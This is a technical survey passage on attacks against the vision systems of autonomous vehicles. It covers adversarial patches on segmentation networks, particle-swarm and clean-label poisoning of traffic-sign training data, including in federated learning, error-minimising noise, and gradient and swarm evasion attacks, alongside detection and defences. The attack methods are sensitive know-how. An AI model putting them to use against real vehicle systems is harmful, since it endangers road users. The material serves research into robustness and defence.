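An attacker who knows about the detector can penalise large activations while optimising the patch. When Rossolini and colleagues tried this, the patches that escaped detection did little more damage than random ones. The detector was less reliable outdoors. After the group lowered the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the detector flagged two of the later frames but missed another in which the poster had altered several areas.

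### Networks that use the whole image

How far a patch's effect spreads depends on which parts of the image the network uses to label each pixel. A convolution combines values from a small neighbourhood, so a distant patch has little influence. PSPNet also averages features over large regions, up to the whole image, and passes these averages to every pixel. A patch that distorts the averages can therefore change labels anywhere in the image.

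The 2022 papers only hint at this explanation. The supplement describes PSPNet as having "weak spatial robustness", and Rossolini and colleagues remark that real-time networks usually lack the elaborate modules that may make larger ones easier to attack. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) state the explanation explicitly in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, after testing 14 networks on Cityscapes. These included SegFormer, whose attention mechanism lets each position draw on information from all the others.

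Adding noise to a square of 100×100 pixels in the middle of each image reduced a transformer's accuracy outside the square from 73% to 25% when the noise was limited to 16 brightness levels, and to 17% when it was limited to 32. The convolutional network DeepLabV3, with a ResNet base, lost much less accuracy. The transformers did little better when a larger square was placed in a corner of the image.

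This noise differs from a printed patch because it changes the existing pixels by a limited amount and the attacker computes it anew for every image. The scores also pool three attacks on the same square and count a pixel as lost if any of them changes its label, so no single image shows all that damage. But even one attack on a 200×200-pixel square removed about 60% of SegFormer's accuracy outside the square, and five pooled attacks removed about 95%.

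Wide context helps a network withstand random disturbances. After Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues put strong random noise on half of each image, a SegFormer had an accuracy of 78% in the clean half and 42% in the noisy half, compared with 58% and 16% for the DeepLabV3 with a ResNet base. Song and colleagues argue that context can also weaken an attack, because a network that recognises a rider can use this to correct its label for the motorcycle. Both effects are plausible. Context provides useful evidence as long as most of it is accurate, but an optimised patch uses the same connections to spread false evidence. A suitably weighted average of the outputs of a convolutional network and a SegFormer kept much of the resistance to attacks and reduced the errors under random noise.

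Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested actual patches on newer networks. Their patches measure 200×200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, and the loss counts only pixels that are still correct. These are the mIoU scores on the validation images:

| Network | Random patch | Patch optimised for this network |
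|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% |

SegFormer's large loss fits the explanation, and in one published example the label "building" replaced sky and vegetation far from the patch. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the damage stays local on convolutional networks, but their examples of this come from PIDNet-L, ICNet and BiSeNetV1, on which the attack had much less effect. BiSeNetV2 is also convolutional, and it lost even more than SegFormer. Network type alone is therefore not enough to predict how far a patch's effect will spread.

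Their test is also less realistic than the simulator. They scaled and flipped the street images during the optimisation but always pasted the patch unchanged in the centre. The scores measure how vulnerable the networks are to a fixed digital square, not whether the patch would still work when filmed by a camera.

In both groups' tests, patches had little effect on networks they were not optimised for. When Nesti and colleagues moved 200×400 patches between four networks on Cityscapes, the patches lowered the score by 2 to 9 points more than a random patch did, compared with 12 to 50 points on the network they were made for. In the tests by Shekhar and colleagues, a transferred patch never lowered the score by more than a quarter of a point, even between the three sizes of PIDNet. Whole-image noise had often transferred much better. An attacker using a printed patch would probably have to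 obtain the weights of the car's own network or optimise one patch against several networks at once, which Shekhar and colleagues name as their next step.

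## Particle swarms that poison a sign recogniser's training data

Noise and patches act on a network that is already trained. A poisoning attacker has less direct control, because the altered images do harm only through their effect on training.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, by Wang, Wang and Ban, describes an attack by its goal, its strategy, and what the attacker knows and can do. The swarm attacks on sign recognisers are meant to lower the trained model's accuracy, not to make it mistake a particular sign for another. The paper also uses "data poisoning" for attacks at test time, so its count of poisoning attacks is not comparable with a count of attacks on training data.

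### One optimisation problem inside another

The attacker's problem contains the developer's training as a step:

choose D_p to maximise L(D_v, w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(D_c ∪ D_p, w)

D_c is the set of clean training images, D_p the poisoned ones, and D_v the images on which the attacker measures the damage. Training on the clean and poisoned images together produces the weights w\*. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this training the inner problem and the choice of poison the outer one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) adds a limit on the poison's share of the training set. A clean-label attacker must also keep every change too small to notice.

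In an evasion attack, the altered image is a direct input to the loss, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. A poisoned image affects the loss L(D_v, w\*) only by changing the trained weights w\*, so an attacker who wants to follow the gradient must first work out how w\* changes with a pixel value x in the poisoned image.

At the end of training, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero. If x changes a little, w\* must change just enough to keep the slope at zero:

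H · ∂w\*/∂x + ∂²L/∂w∂x = 0

∂w\*/∂x = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂w∂x

L is here the training loss, and H is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights.

We can check the formula on a model with one weight, w. Suppose the training data are ten numbers and the loss is the sum of the squared distances between w and each of them. Training then sets w to their mean. The Hessian is 2 × 10 = 20, and the mixed derivative for one of the numbers, x, is −2, so ∂w\*/∂x = 2/20 = 0.1. This is correct, because raising one of ten numbers by 1 raises their mean by 0.1.

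The main obstacle with a neural network is inverting the Hessian, H. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights and the memory with the square. A small network of one million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, which would take 4 terabytes to store at four bytes each. An efficient exact method is also unlikely, since *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) points out that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic.

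In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues avoided computing the inverse by differentiating through the training procedure. They ran the weight updates in reverse to recover the earlier weights, so the attack needs much less computation. They used it to poison spam filters, malware detectors and classifiers of handwritten digits. The method still has to trace many updates, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this takes so much memory that the attacker produces the poisoned samples one at a time.

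### What it costs to score a particle

A swarm needs none of these derivatives. The attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, measures its error and uses that error as the particle's fitness, so every fitness value may require a training run. The swarm of 20 particles and 50 rounds described earlier makes 1,000 queries in an evasion attack, which take minutes at most. A poisoning attack with the same swarm would require training 1,000 models, which would take about a week at ten minutes per run.

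There are cheaper ways to score a particle. *Poison-splat* (2024), which attacks a method for building 3D scenes from photographs, lists several that earlier gradient-based attacks used. One is to train for only a few steps before each measurement. Another is to leave the model fixed and look at how it responds to the poisoned images. The following figures are for a thousand particles on GTSRB, which has about 39,200 training images. They assume that 1% of these are poisoned, that full training takes 30 passes through the data and that a short run takes 20 updates with 128 images each:

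| How the attacker scores a particle | Images processed per particle | Images processed in the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1.18 million | 1.18 billion |
| Short training run | 2,560 | 2.56 million |
| Fixed model | 392 | 392,000 |

The first two rows also need a test on separate images after each run. The shortcuts need far less computation, but they don't measure the damage to a fully trained model. A poison that confuses a network in its first 20 updates may have no effect after 9,000. A fixed model gives no information about how a poison affects training, only a guess based on which images mislead that model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* treats most poisoning methods as heuristics for the two-level problem, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* predicts that attacks that address this problem directly will be more effective and harder to defend against.

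*Poison-splat* uses a gradient-free search for the outer problem, so the general approach can work outside sign recognition. However, its attack has a different goal, which is to make the victim's training use more computing resources.

The number of unknowns is also a problem for a swarm. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so 392 separately altered images have 1.2 million, too many for a thousand fitness values to determine. The attacker can add one shared pattern to all the images, which reduces the number to 3,072 but makes the poison more uniform and perhaps easier to find. Or the attacker can search for each image's perturbation separately, but then accuracy is nearly useless as a fitness function. GTSRB has 12,630 test images, so the smallest possible drop in accuracy is 0.008 percentage points, and a single poisoned image among 39,200 will often not cause even that. Measuring the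 loss instead of counting errors would give the swarm a finer signal.

That signal is also noisy, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so the same poison gets a different score each time. PSO replaces a particle's best position only when it finds a higher score, so one lucky training run can keep pulling the particle, or the whole swarm, toward a mediocre position for the rest of the search. Averaging the score over repeated runs helps, but computation increases in proportion to the number of runs.

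The winning particle's score is also too high, because it is the highest of a thousand noisy measurements. The attacker therefore has to measure the final poison on images that were not used in the search. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* criticises some researchers for optimising and testing a poison on the same samples.

### PAPSO

*Poisoning and Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents PAPSO (poisoning attack with particle swarm optimisation), which injects crafted samples into a traffic sign recogniser's training set so that the trained system classifies signs less accurately. The paper also introduces EAPSO, which uses a swarm to perturb signs at test time, and proposes some defences. Wang and colleagues cite PAPSO as evidence that an attacker can reach a vehicle's vision system during training as well as on the road.

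PAPSO is important mainly because of the access it assumes. An attacker can add samples without breaking into the developer's computers, because developers collect sign images from public datasets and from vehicles, and either source could include crafted ones. But the developer's model does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the samples, so there is nothing to query. The attacker has to train a stand-in on similar data and hope that the poison has the same effect on the real model. Transfer is harder here than in an evasion attack, where the target's weights are already fixed.

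### Clean labels and hybrid swarms

Cui and colleagues kept the labels correct, because a developer who looks through the new samples will easily find a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80". Their *Data Poisoning Attack Using Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization* (2022) perturbs a small portion of the GTSRB images and treats the target as a black box. They report that accuracy clearly fell in sign classifiers trained on these data.

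A network can learn the wrong thing from correctly labelled pictures. An attacker might alter pictures of "speed limit 50" signs so that a stand-in model detects features of "speed limit 80" in them, while the label remains 50 and a person still sees a 50 sign. A network trained on these pictures learns to associate the features of an 80 sign with the label 50, and may later classify a clean 80 sign as 50. The unaltered 80 signs in the training data counteract this effect, so a small share of poisoned pictures has to be quite misleading to make a difference.

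The search for such perturbations can easily stall. *AI augmented edge and fog computing for Internet of Health Things (IoHT)*, a review that covers PSO as a scheduling method, lists getting stuck in local optima among PSO's flaws. Once every particle has gathered around one fairly good perturbation, the pulls towards the best positions are close to zero, so little moves the swarm away from it.

Cui and colleagues combined PSO with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution. If the new candidate is worse by d, the probability of accepting it is

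exp(−d/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Take a particle whose best perturbation costs the model 6 points of accuracy and whose new one costs it 4, so that d = 2. At T = 4, the search accepts the new perturbation with a probability of 61%. At T = 0.5, the probability is 2%. A hybrid can use this rule to decide which position a particle treats as its best. Early in the run, the particles can then walk away from a local extreme, and later the search behaves like ordinary PSO. With noisy training runs there is a further benefit, since a position that owes its score to luck does not stay in place for ever.

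A second attack combined PSO with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates by crossover and mutation. Crossover joins parts of two existing candidates. If two perturbations change four pixels by (+2, −1, 0, +2) and (−2, −1, +2, 0) brightness levels, a cut in the middle gives the child (+2, −1, +2, 0). Crossover is useful when one perturbation has a good left half and the other a good right half, because PSO would pull one whole perturbation towards the other and could spoil both halves on the way.

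Mutation changes a few values at random. Both parents in the example have −1 at the second pixel. If all the particles and their best positions have that value, both pulls in the velocity formula are zero there, and once the remaining velocity has died away, PSO can no longer change the pixel. A mutation to +1 allows PSO to search over that pixel again.

Neither addition reduces the computation needed for each fitness value. A hybrid is worth its extra complexity only if it finds a better poison than plain PSO with the same number of training runs. The baseline for the poison itself should be random noise of the same size on the same images, because any damage to training images may reduce accuracy slightly.

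### Poisoning a model that many cars train together

Cui, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks With Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithms Against Federated Learning*, tested both hybrids on sign recognition in connected vehicles. In federated learning, the cars train one model together without sharing their images. A server sends the current global model to the cars, each car trains it further on its own images and sends back the new weights, and the server combines them. In the simplest version it takes an average, weighted by the number of images:

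w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where K is the number of cars, and car k has n_k images and returns the weights w_k. Then the next round begins. The images stay in the car, which protects privacy and saves bandwidth.

Suppose ten cars have equally many images and a tenth of one car's images are poisoned, which is only 1% of all the training images. For some weight, the nine clean cars return 0.50 and the tenth returns 0.90, so the average is 0.54. In the next round, the nine cars lower the weight towards 0.50 and the tenth raises it again, so the poison keeps a limited but permanent influence.

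Cui and colleagues report that even a small portion of poisoned data significantly reduced the global model's accuracy. They also write that the distributed nature of federated learning makes it more vulnerable to poisoning. The distribution matters because the developer can't inspect the images. Only the car's owner can, so a filter for suspicious ones has to run inside the car, where the attacker may be able to switch it off. Averaging alone doesn't explain the added vulnerability, since it dilutes the poison about as much as ordinary training on a pooled dataset would.

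The black-box assumption doesn't hold for all attackers, because every participating car receives the global model's weights. An attacker who controls the car's software has white-box access and could use gradients instead of a swarm. That attacker could also leave the images alone and send back false weights, which can slow the global model's training and lower its accuracy. A swarm makes more sense for someone who can tamper with the stored images but can't read the model.

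*Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes a way to poison training data using gradients, though for networked devices in general and not for traffic signs. The attack uses cosine similarity to compare the gradient that a poisoned image produces in normal training with the gradient of an adversarial loss, which is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. When the two gradients point in similar directions, normal training on the correctly labelled poisoned image moves the weights the way the attacker wants. The attacker can check this without a full training run.

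The attacker waits until the global model has nearly converged, so that later rounds have less time to undo the damage. The attack succeeds with high probability when 1% of the data is poisoned. It also evaded Byzantine aggregation, a family of defences meant to limit the effect of participants that return abnormal weights to the server. Clean-label poison is well suited to evading these defences because its updates come from ordinary training and can look much like those of other participants.

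The poisoned images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about a quarter of a brightness level or less. Their reported average structural similarity to the originals is almost 0.93, where 1 means identical. These figures are hard to reconcile, because such a small change should leave the similarity very close to 1. One of them was probably calculated on a different brightness scale, so the claim that the poison is invisible is less certain than it would seem from the signal-to-noise ratio alone.

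### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

In June 2025, a gradient-based attack with error-minimising noise lowered a sign recogniser's accuracy from 99.90% to 10.6%, the largest published drop from poisoned sign data. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) had proposed this noise as a protection that people could add to their photographs before publishing them, so that nobody could train a useful face recogniser on the pictures.

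The noise makes the training images easier. Its designer solves

minimise over θ the average of [the minimum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every component of δ between −ε and +ε

The inner problem minimises the loss, whereas adversarial training maximises it. To solve the problem approximately, the attacker alternates between training a model for a few steps on the noisy images and updating the noise for a few steps against that model. Each noise update is a PGD step with the sign reversed, so it lowers the loss for the correct label. This is much easier than the usual poisoning problem because both levels minimise the same loss, and the attacker doesn't have to estimate how a finished model will perform on clean images.

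Easy images ruin the training because a network learns from its errors. At the start of training on a clean image, the probability p of the true class may be 0.1, and the cross-entropy slope of 1 − p = 0.9 pushes the weights towards whatever distinguishes this sign from others. If faint noise already identifies the class, p soon rises to 0.999 and the slope falls to 0.001, which leaves almost no pressure to learn the sign's shape, colours or number. The network learns to classify signs by the noise, so it has nothing to classify them by on the road, where the noise is absent.

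*Unlearnable Examples* describes sample-wise noise, which is separate for each image, and class-wise noise, which is the same for all images of a class. The mechanism is easiest to see in the class-wise form. If every stop sign in the training set has the same faint pattern, that pattern alone is enough to identify the class in the training data.

The developer will probably not notice this poison during training. The loss falls quickly, and if some of the poisoned images are held back for validation, the model will do well on those too, since they have the same sort of noise. A test on independently collected images would reveal the failure immediately, because the developer would notice an accuracy of 10.6%. The developer would then lose time and data, but the model would never reach a car. A swarm attack that lowers accuracy by a few points is much less impressive but could be more dangerous,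 since a developer might blame the drop on a difficult dataset.

The two kinds of poison also need very different shares of the training set. Misleading images can work in small numbers because they pull the network towards wrong answers. Error-minimising noise only removes an image's value for learning, so the network can still learn from every clean image. If an attacker altered 80% of the GTSRB training images, about 7,800 would remain clean, an average of about 180 per class. The loss on these images would stay high until the network learned from them. An attacker who wants a collapse like the one in 2025 must therefore reach nearly the whole training set, for example by circulating a doctored copy of a public dataset. *Unlearnable Examples* also restricts the noise to single classes, which reduces the number of images the attacker must alter. To ruin only the recognition of stop signs,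 the attacker would have to alter nearly all the stop signs but could leave the other signs unchanged.

### Getting the signs back

Nonlinear transformations of the training images restored the accuracy in the 2025 experiments to 96.05%. A likely reason is that they break the regularity of the noise. Take pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise that adds 0.031, or 8 brightness levels. Halving all values also halves the noise everywhere, so its pattern survives and the network can still use it. Squaring them has a different effect:

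| Original value | Squared | Squared after adding noise | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.611 | 0.048 |

The same noise is now almost three times as strong on the bright pixel as on the dark one. Its pattern depends on the underlying image and also changes if the transformation varies during training. The sign's outline and digits survive, so the network has to learn those.

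The recovery is incomplete, although the percentages look close. Accuracy of 99.90% means one error in 1,000 signs, while 96.05% means about 40. A developer who knows that the data are poisoned would do better to use a clean copy of the dataset than the transformation.

Adversarial training can also make the noise ineffective. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that adversarial examples made from the noisy images still raise the loss considerably, so the network has errors to learn from again. In effect, the adversarial changes made during training disrupt the noise, so it no longer reliably predicts the class.

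*Robust Unlearnable Examples* goes on to propose a stronger noise that keeps the loss low even during adversarial training. It adds a third level to the problem:

minimise over θ the average of [the minimum over δ of the maximum over η of L(θ, x + δ + η, y)]

Here δ is the attacker's noise and η the perturbation that the developer's training adds. If the developer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, η can equal −δ and remove the noise. The attacker therefore needs a larger budget than the developer, and larger noise is easier to see.

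Developers could avoid this by detecting the poison before training. The 2025 work included a detection model that identified poisoned data with a success rate of over 99%, even when people could not see the perturbation. That rate is plausible because this kind of noise is designed to contain a pattern that a network can pick up very easily. The noise also has to be present in nearly every image, so a developer only needs to check a sample. If a detector missed 1% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, it would flag about 99 of 100 images from a fully poisoned set and about one of 100 from a clean set.

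The same detector has a much harder task when only a small portion of the images are poisoned. If 1% of the GTSRB training images were poisoned, it would catch about 388 of the 392 and wrongly flag about 388 clean ones. Half the flagged images would be clean, although discarding them all would remove only 2% of the data. This calculation assumes that the detector recognises perturbations from a swarm as well as it recognises error-minimising noise, which contains a much more regular signal.

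## Invisible noise on traffic signs, by gradient and by swarm

An attacker can test a candidate image on a trained sign classifier with one pass through the network instead of a whole training run. To find faint noise that makes the classifier misread a cropped sign, the attacker can follow the gradient or use swarm optimisation.

### One gradient step against ten

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers on all 47 sign types in LISA. They then attacked it with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD. These are the shares of signs that it still classified correctly:

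| ε | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| 0.05 | – | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.15 | – | 4.46% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |
| 0.40 | 8.83% | – |
| 0.50 | 7.86% | – |
| 0.60 | 7.29% | – |

PGD did more damage at ε = 0.10 than FGSM did at ε = 0.60. Increasing ε only moves FGSM's image further in the same direction, while PGD can change direction after each step and find a damaging image much closer to the original.

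PGD's scores are identical at budgets of 0.20 and 0.30 because its ten steps of 0.02 can move a value by at most 0.20, leaving the extra budget unused. The last PGD row therefore does not show how the network performs under an attack that uses the full budget of 0.30.

Tadessa and colleagues do not state the scale of ε, which determines how faint the noise is. They normalise the images with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, which usually stretches the brightness range from 0–1 to between −1 and 1. An ε of 0.05 is about 6 brightness levels if it refers to the stretched values and about 13 if it refers to the original ones. FGSM needed ε = 0.30 to push accuracy below 10%, which is 38 or 77 levels and plainly visible in either case.

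The classifier was also an easy target. A network that misreads 15% of clean signs probably gets many of the others right only by a narrow margin, so a little noise can overturn those answers. By comparison, *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) trained LISA-CNN on the 16 most common LISA signs and reached 98.69% accuracy on validation images. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly kept to those 16 signs because the rarer ones have too few examples.

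Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, attacked three stronger classifiers on GTSRB. Their PGD also took ten steps, from a random start:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 92.15% | 46.90% | 41.62% |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 96.04% | 56.77% | 51.29% |
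| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 96.77% | 55.47% | 51.12% |

These budgets, given on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, equal about 8 and 13 levels in an 8-bit image. FGSM, which takes one step, lowered the networks' accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while PGD lowered it by 41 to 53 points in ten steps. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made all three networks look robust. Gradient masking may be one reason for the gap. A good classifier is often almost certain about a clean image, which can leave gradients so small that rounding errors spoil them. FGSM has only one try with these gradients, while PGD starts slightly away from the clean image and gets ten tries.

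Even the PGD scores are probably too high. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on a second sign dataset, ArTS, where EfficientNetB0 was 92.14% accurate at ε = 0.03 and 92.21% accurate at ε = 0.05. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so an attack that found the worst perturbation would reduce accuracy at least as much at ε = 0.05. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that ten steps did not get close to the worst case.

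Gao and colleagues also graded every confusion of two signs by how dangerous it would be on the road. The most severe grade includes reading a 30 speed limit as 80. On 6,315 GTSRB images, PGD at ε = 0.03 raised the number of severe errors from 33 to 539 for AlexNet, from 20 to 195 for VGG16 and from 16 to 118 for EfficientNetB0. EfficientNetB0 misread slightly more signs than VGG16 under this attack, but far fewer of its errors were severe. Accuracy under an untargeted attack is therefore a poor guide to danger. The attack only pushes the image away from the right class, and many of the resulting errors would hardly matter to a driver.

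As a defence, they let the three networks vote, giving more influence to those that make fewer dangerous errors, and report that the vote was more robust than a single network. An attacker who has the weights of all three networks can still treat the vote as one large network, because a weighted average of probabilities has a gradient.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017 is a minimum-norm attack on classifiers, as ALMA prox is on segmentation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its objective, for noise measured by Euclidean length, as

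minimise over δ: ‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ)

The first term is the sum of the squared changes. L is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. A common choice is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the next highest score, or zero once it no longer does. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose one perturbation has a squared length of 4 and leaves the true class ahead by 1, while another has a squared length of 9 and fools the classifier. At c = 1, the totals are 4 + 1 = 5 and 9 + 0 = 9, so minimising the total selects the perturbation that fails. At c = 10, the totals are 4 + 10 = 14 and 9 + 0 = 9, so it selects the one that works. If c is too large, the optimisation puts very little weight on keeping the noise small. The attacker therefore repeats the optimisation with several values of c, which makes the attack much slower than FGSM.

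Pavlitska and colleagues describe how Sitawarin and colleagues combined this method with EOT in 2018 to attack the traffic sign classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Sitawarin's team altered a logo, an advertisement or a blank sign until the classifier classified it as a traffic sign of their choice. This tests whether a classifier will label something as a traffic sign when a person sees none, rather than how little noise would make it misclassify a stop sign.

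### EAPSO and the swarm's search

*Poisoning and Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles*, which introduced the poisoning attack PAPSO, also presents EAPSO (evasion attack with particle swarm optimisation). EAPSO uses a swarm to search for a barely perceptible perturbation that makes the trained recogniser misclassify one chosen image of a sign.

AdversarialPSO, the general image attack by Mosli and colleagues, shows how such a search can work. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack started each of its ten particles with 5% of the image's values altered, or about 154 of the 3,072 in a 32×32 colour image. Altering a larger share spreads the swarm more widely but starts it further from the original image.

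The fitness of an altered image x′ is

|p₀ − p₁| − (c/n) · ‖x − x′‖

where p₀ is the classifier's confidence in its original answer on the clean image x, p₁ is its confidence in that answer on x′, and the second term penalises distance. If an alteration of length 1.4 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.55, the first term is 0.43. With c = 1, as in the experiments, and n as the number of values, the penalty is only 1.4/3,072, or 0.0005. It can decide between two particles that lower the confidence equally, but it hardly restrains the swarm otherwise.

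(The absolute value is an odd choice, because a rise in confidence would score as well as a fall. It does little harm when the classifier starts out nearly certain, since its confidence then has almost no room to rise.)

On CIFAR-10, the clip initially lets each pixel value change by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. If the best fitness has not improved for five rounds, the attack doubles both this limit and the step size, so an image that is hard to attack can end up with much more visible noise. The attack stops after 20 rounds without improvement.

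This version of PSO uses only the sign of the velocity, so the strengths of the two pulls matter only where they act in opposite directions. Mosli and colleagues got better results when the pull towards each particle's own best position was strong at the start and gradually gave way to the pull towards the group's best.

In each round, the attack also makes two checks that take little computation. It resets one particle to the original image and moves it a single step towards the group's best position, and it tests the average of all particles. Both images tend to lie near the original, so if one of them fools the classifier, its noise is already small.

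Once the swarm has found an image that fools the classifier, a reduction phase removes unnecessary noise. It repeatedly halves a change, querying the classifier each time, until the classification is correct again, then undoes the last halving. If the swarm raised a pixel value from 100 to 112, the phase tries 106 and then 103. If the classification is correct at 103, the value stays at 106. Making the noise fainter therefore requires more queries.

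### Moving blocks instead of single pixels

In 2020 the group revised the attack to divide the image into blocks of pixels and give each particle a different set of blocks to change. In each round, every particle receives new blocks and its own directions for changing them, and the blocks get smaller as the search continues.

If the attack first divides a 32×32 image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, each of the three colour channels has 16 blocks, so the swarm has 48 unknowns instead of 3,072. Blocks of 4×4 pixels would give 192. Coarse blocks let the swarm quickly find which regions the classifier depends on, but every pixel in a block moves in the same direction, even where changing only some of them would be enough.

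If a move makes the fitness negative, the revised attack tries the opposite move. This usually works because the classifier is nearly linear, a property FGSM also exploits. If brightening a block raises the classifier's confidence by 0.02, darkening it by the same amount should lower the confidence by roughly 0.02.

The revised attack succeeded on 96.9% of ImageNet images, up from 82.0% for the 2019 version, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.6% to 94.9%. The gain on ImageNet, which has the largest images, is consistent with the idea that blocks help most when there are many unknowns, although the revision also changed other parts of the attack.

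The 2019 paper had already divided the image differently in a second attack, SWISS. Each particle gets its own stretch of pixel values and pushes all of them to their limits. The attack keeps only the stretches that change the classifier's answer, divides these among the particles and repeats. SWISS did well on small images, but on ImageNet it succeeded on 71% of images and needed 8,429 queries on average, about three times as many as AdversarialPSO.

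### Success rates and query counts

None of the AdversarialPSO results are for traffic signs. Mosli and colleagues tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared their attack with GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm, and ZOO, which estimates the gradient from queries. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate and the average number of queries per image:

| Images | AdversarialPSO | GenAttack | ZOO |
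|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% / 593 | 94.5% / 1,801 | 100% / 384,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% / 1,224 | 98.1% / 1,360 | 100% / 128,000 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% / 2,833 | 74.7% / 8,590 | 88.9% / 1,280,000 |

AdversarialPSO's lead over GenAttack on ImageNet depends on Mosli and colleagues stopping GenAttack after 5,000 steps. GenAttack's developers allowed 100,000 and reported 100% success with an average of 11,081 queries. The ImageNet figures for AdversarialPSO also come from only 150 images.

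ZOO used about a hundred times as many queries as AdversarialPSO on CIFAR-10, but its noise was far fainter, with an average Euclidean length of 0.20 compared with 1.41. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in each image, these lengths correspond to changes of about 1 and 6.5 brightness levels. AdversarialPSO needs fewer queries partly because it accepts a perturbation that is good enough.

A separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 images shows what a stricter limit costs. This test used a fixed limit and no reduction phase:

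| Particles | Largest change per value | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 (38 levels) | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 (38 levels) | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 (38 levels) | 96% | 1,618 |
| 100 | 0.10 (26 levels) | 90% | 2,184 |
| 100 | 0.075 (19 levels) | 83% | 2,764 |

Halving the limit lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points and raised the number of queries by 71%. The strictest limit in this test is still more than twice the 8 levels common in research on gradient-based attacks.

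Targeted attacks, which an attacker would need to make a car's classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, were harder. The swarm reached the chosen class in about 72% of attempts on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose to 6,512.

*ABCAttack* (Cao, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses a swarm method modelled on foraging bees instead of flocking birds. When a candidate has not improved for some time, the search replaces it with a new one chosen at random, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a mediocre solution. The attack's untargeted success rates were 100% on MNIST, 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on ImageNet. Like AdversarialPSO, it needs the classifier's probabilities.

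### Gradient and swarm side by side

Mosli and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had got right, so the accuracies on signs need converting before they can stand next to the swarm's success rates. The last column below gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned wrong. For the signs, it assumes that the noise corrected no image that the classifier had already misread:

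| Attack | Images | Access | Cost | Size of change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | LISA signs | Weights | 1 gradient | at most 0.10 | 80% |
| PGD | LISA signs | Weights | 10 gradients | at most 0.10 | 94% |
| FGSM | GTSRB signs, EfficientNetB0 | Weights | 1 gradient | at most 0.03 | 1% |
| PGD | GTSRB signs, EfficientNetB0 | Weights | 10 gradients | at most 0.03 | 43% |
| AdversarialPSO | CIFAR-10 photographs | Confidence scores | 1,224 queries | typically 0.026 | 99.6% |
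| Carlini-Wagner on a substitute | CIFAR-10 photographs | Queries only | 4,650 queries, once | typically 0.054 | 25% |

The table does not show that a swarm beats PGD, because AdversarialPSO attacked photographs with a limit that could grow, while PGD attacked signs with a fixed limit and stopped after ten steps. The sizes also measure different things. One is the maximum change to any pixel value, and the other is an average change. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same GTSRB classifier with the same ε, and continue PGD until more steps did no more damage.

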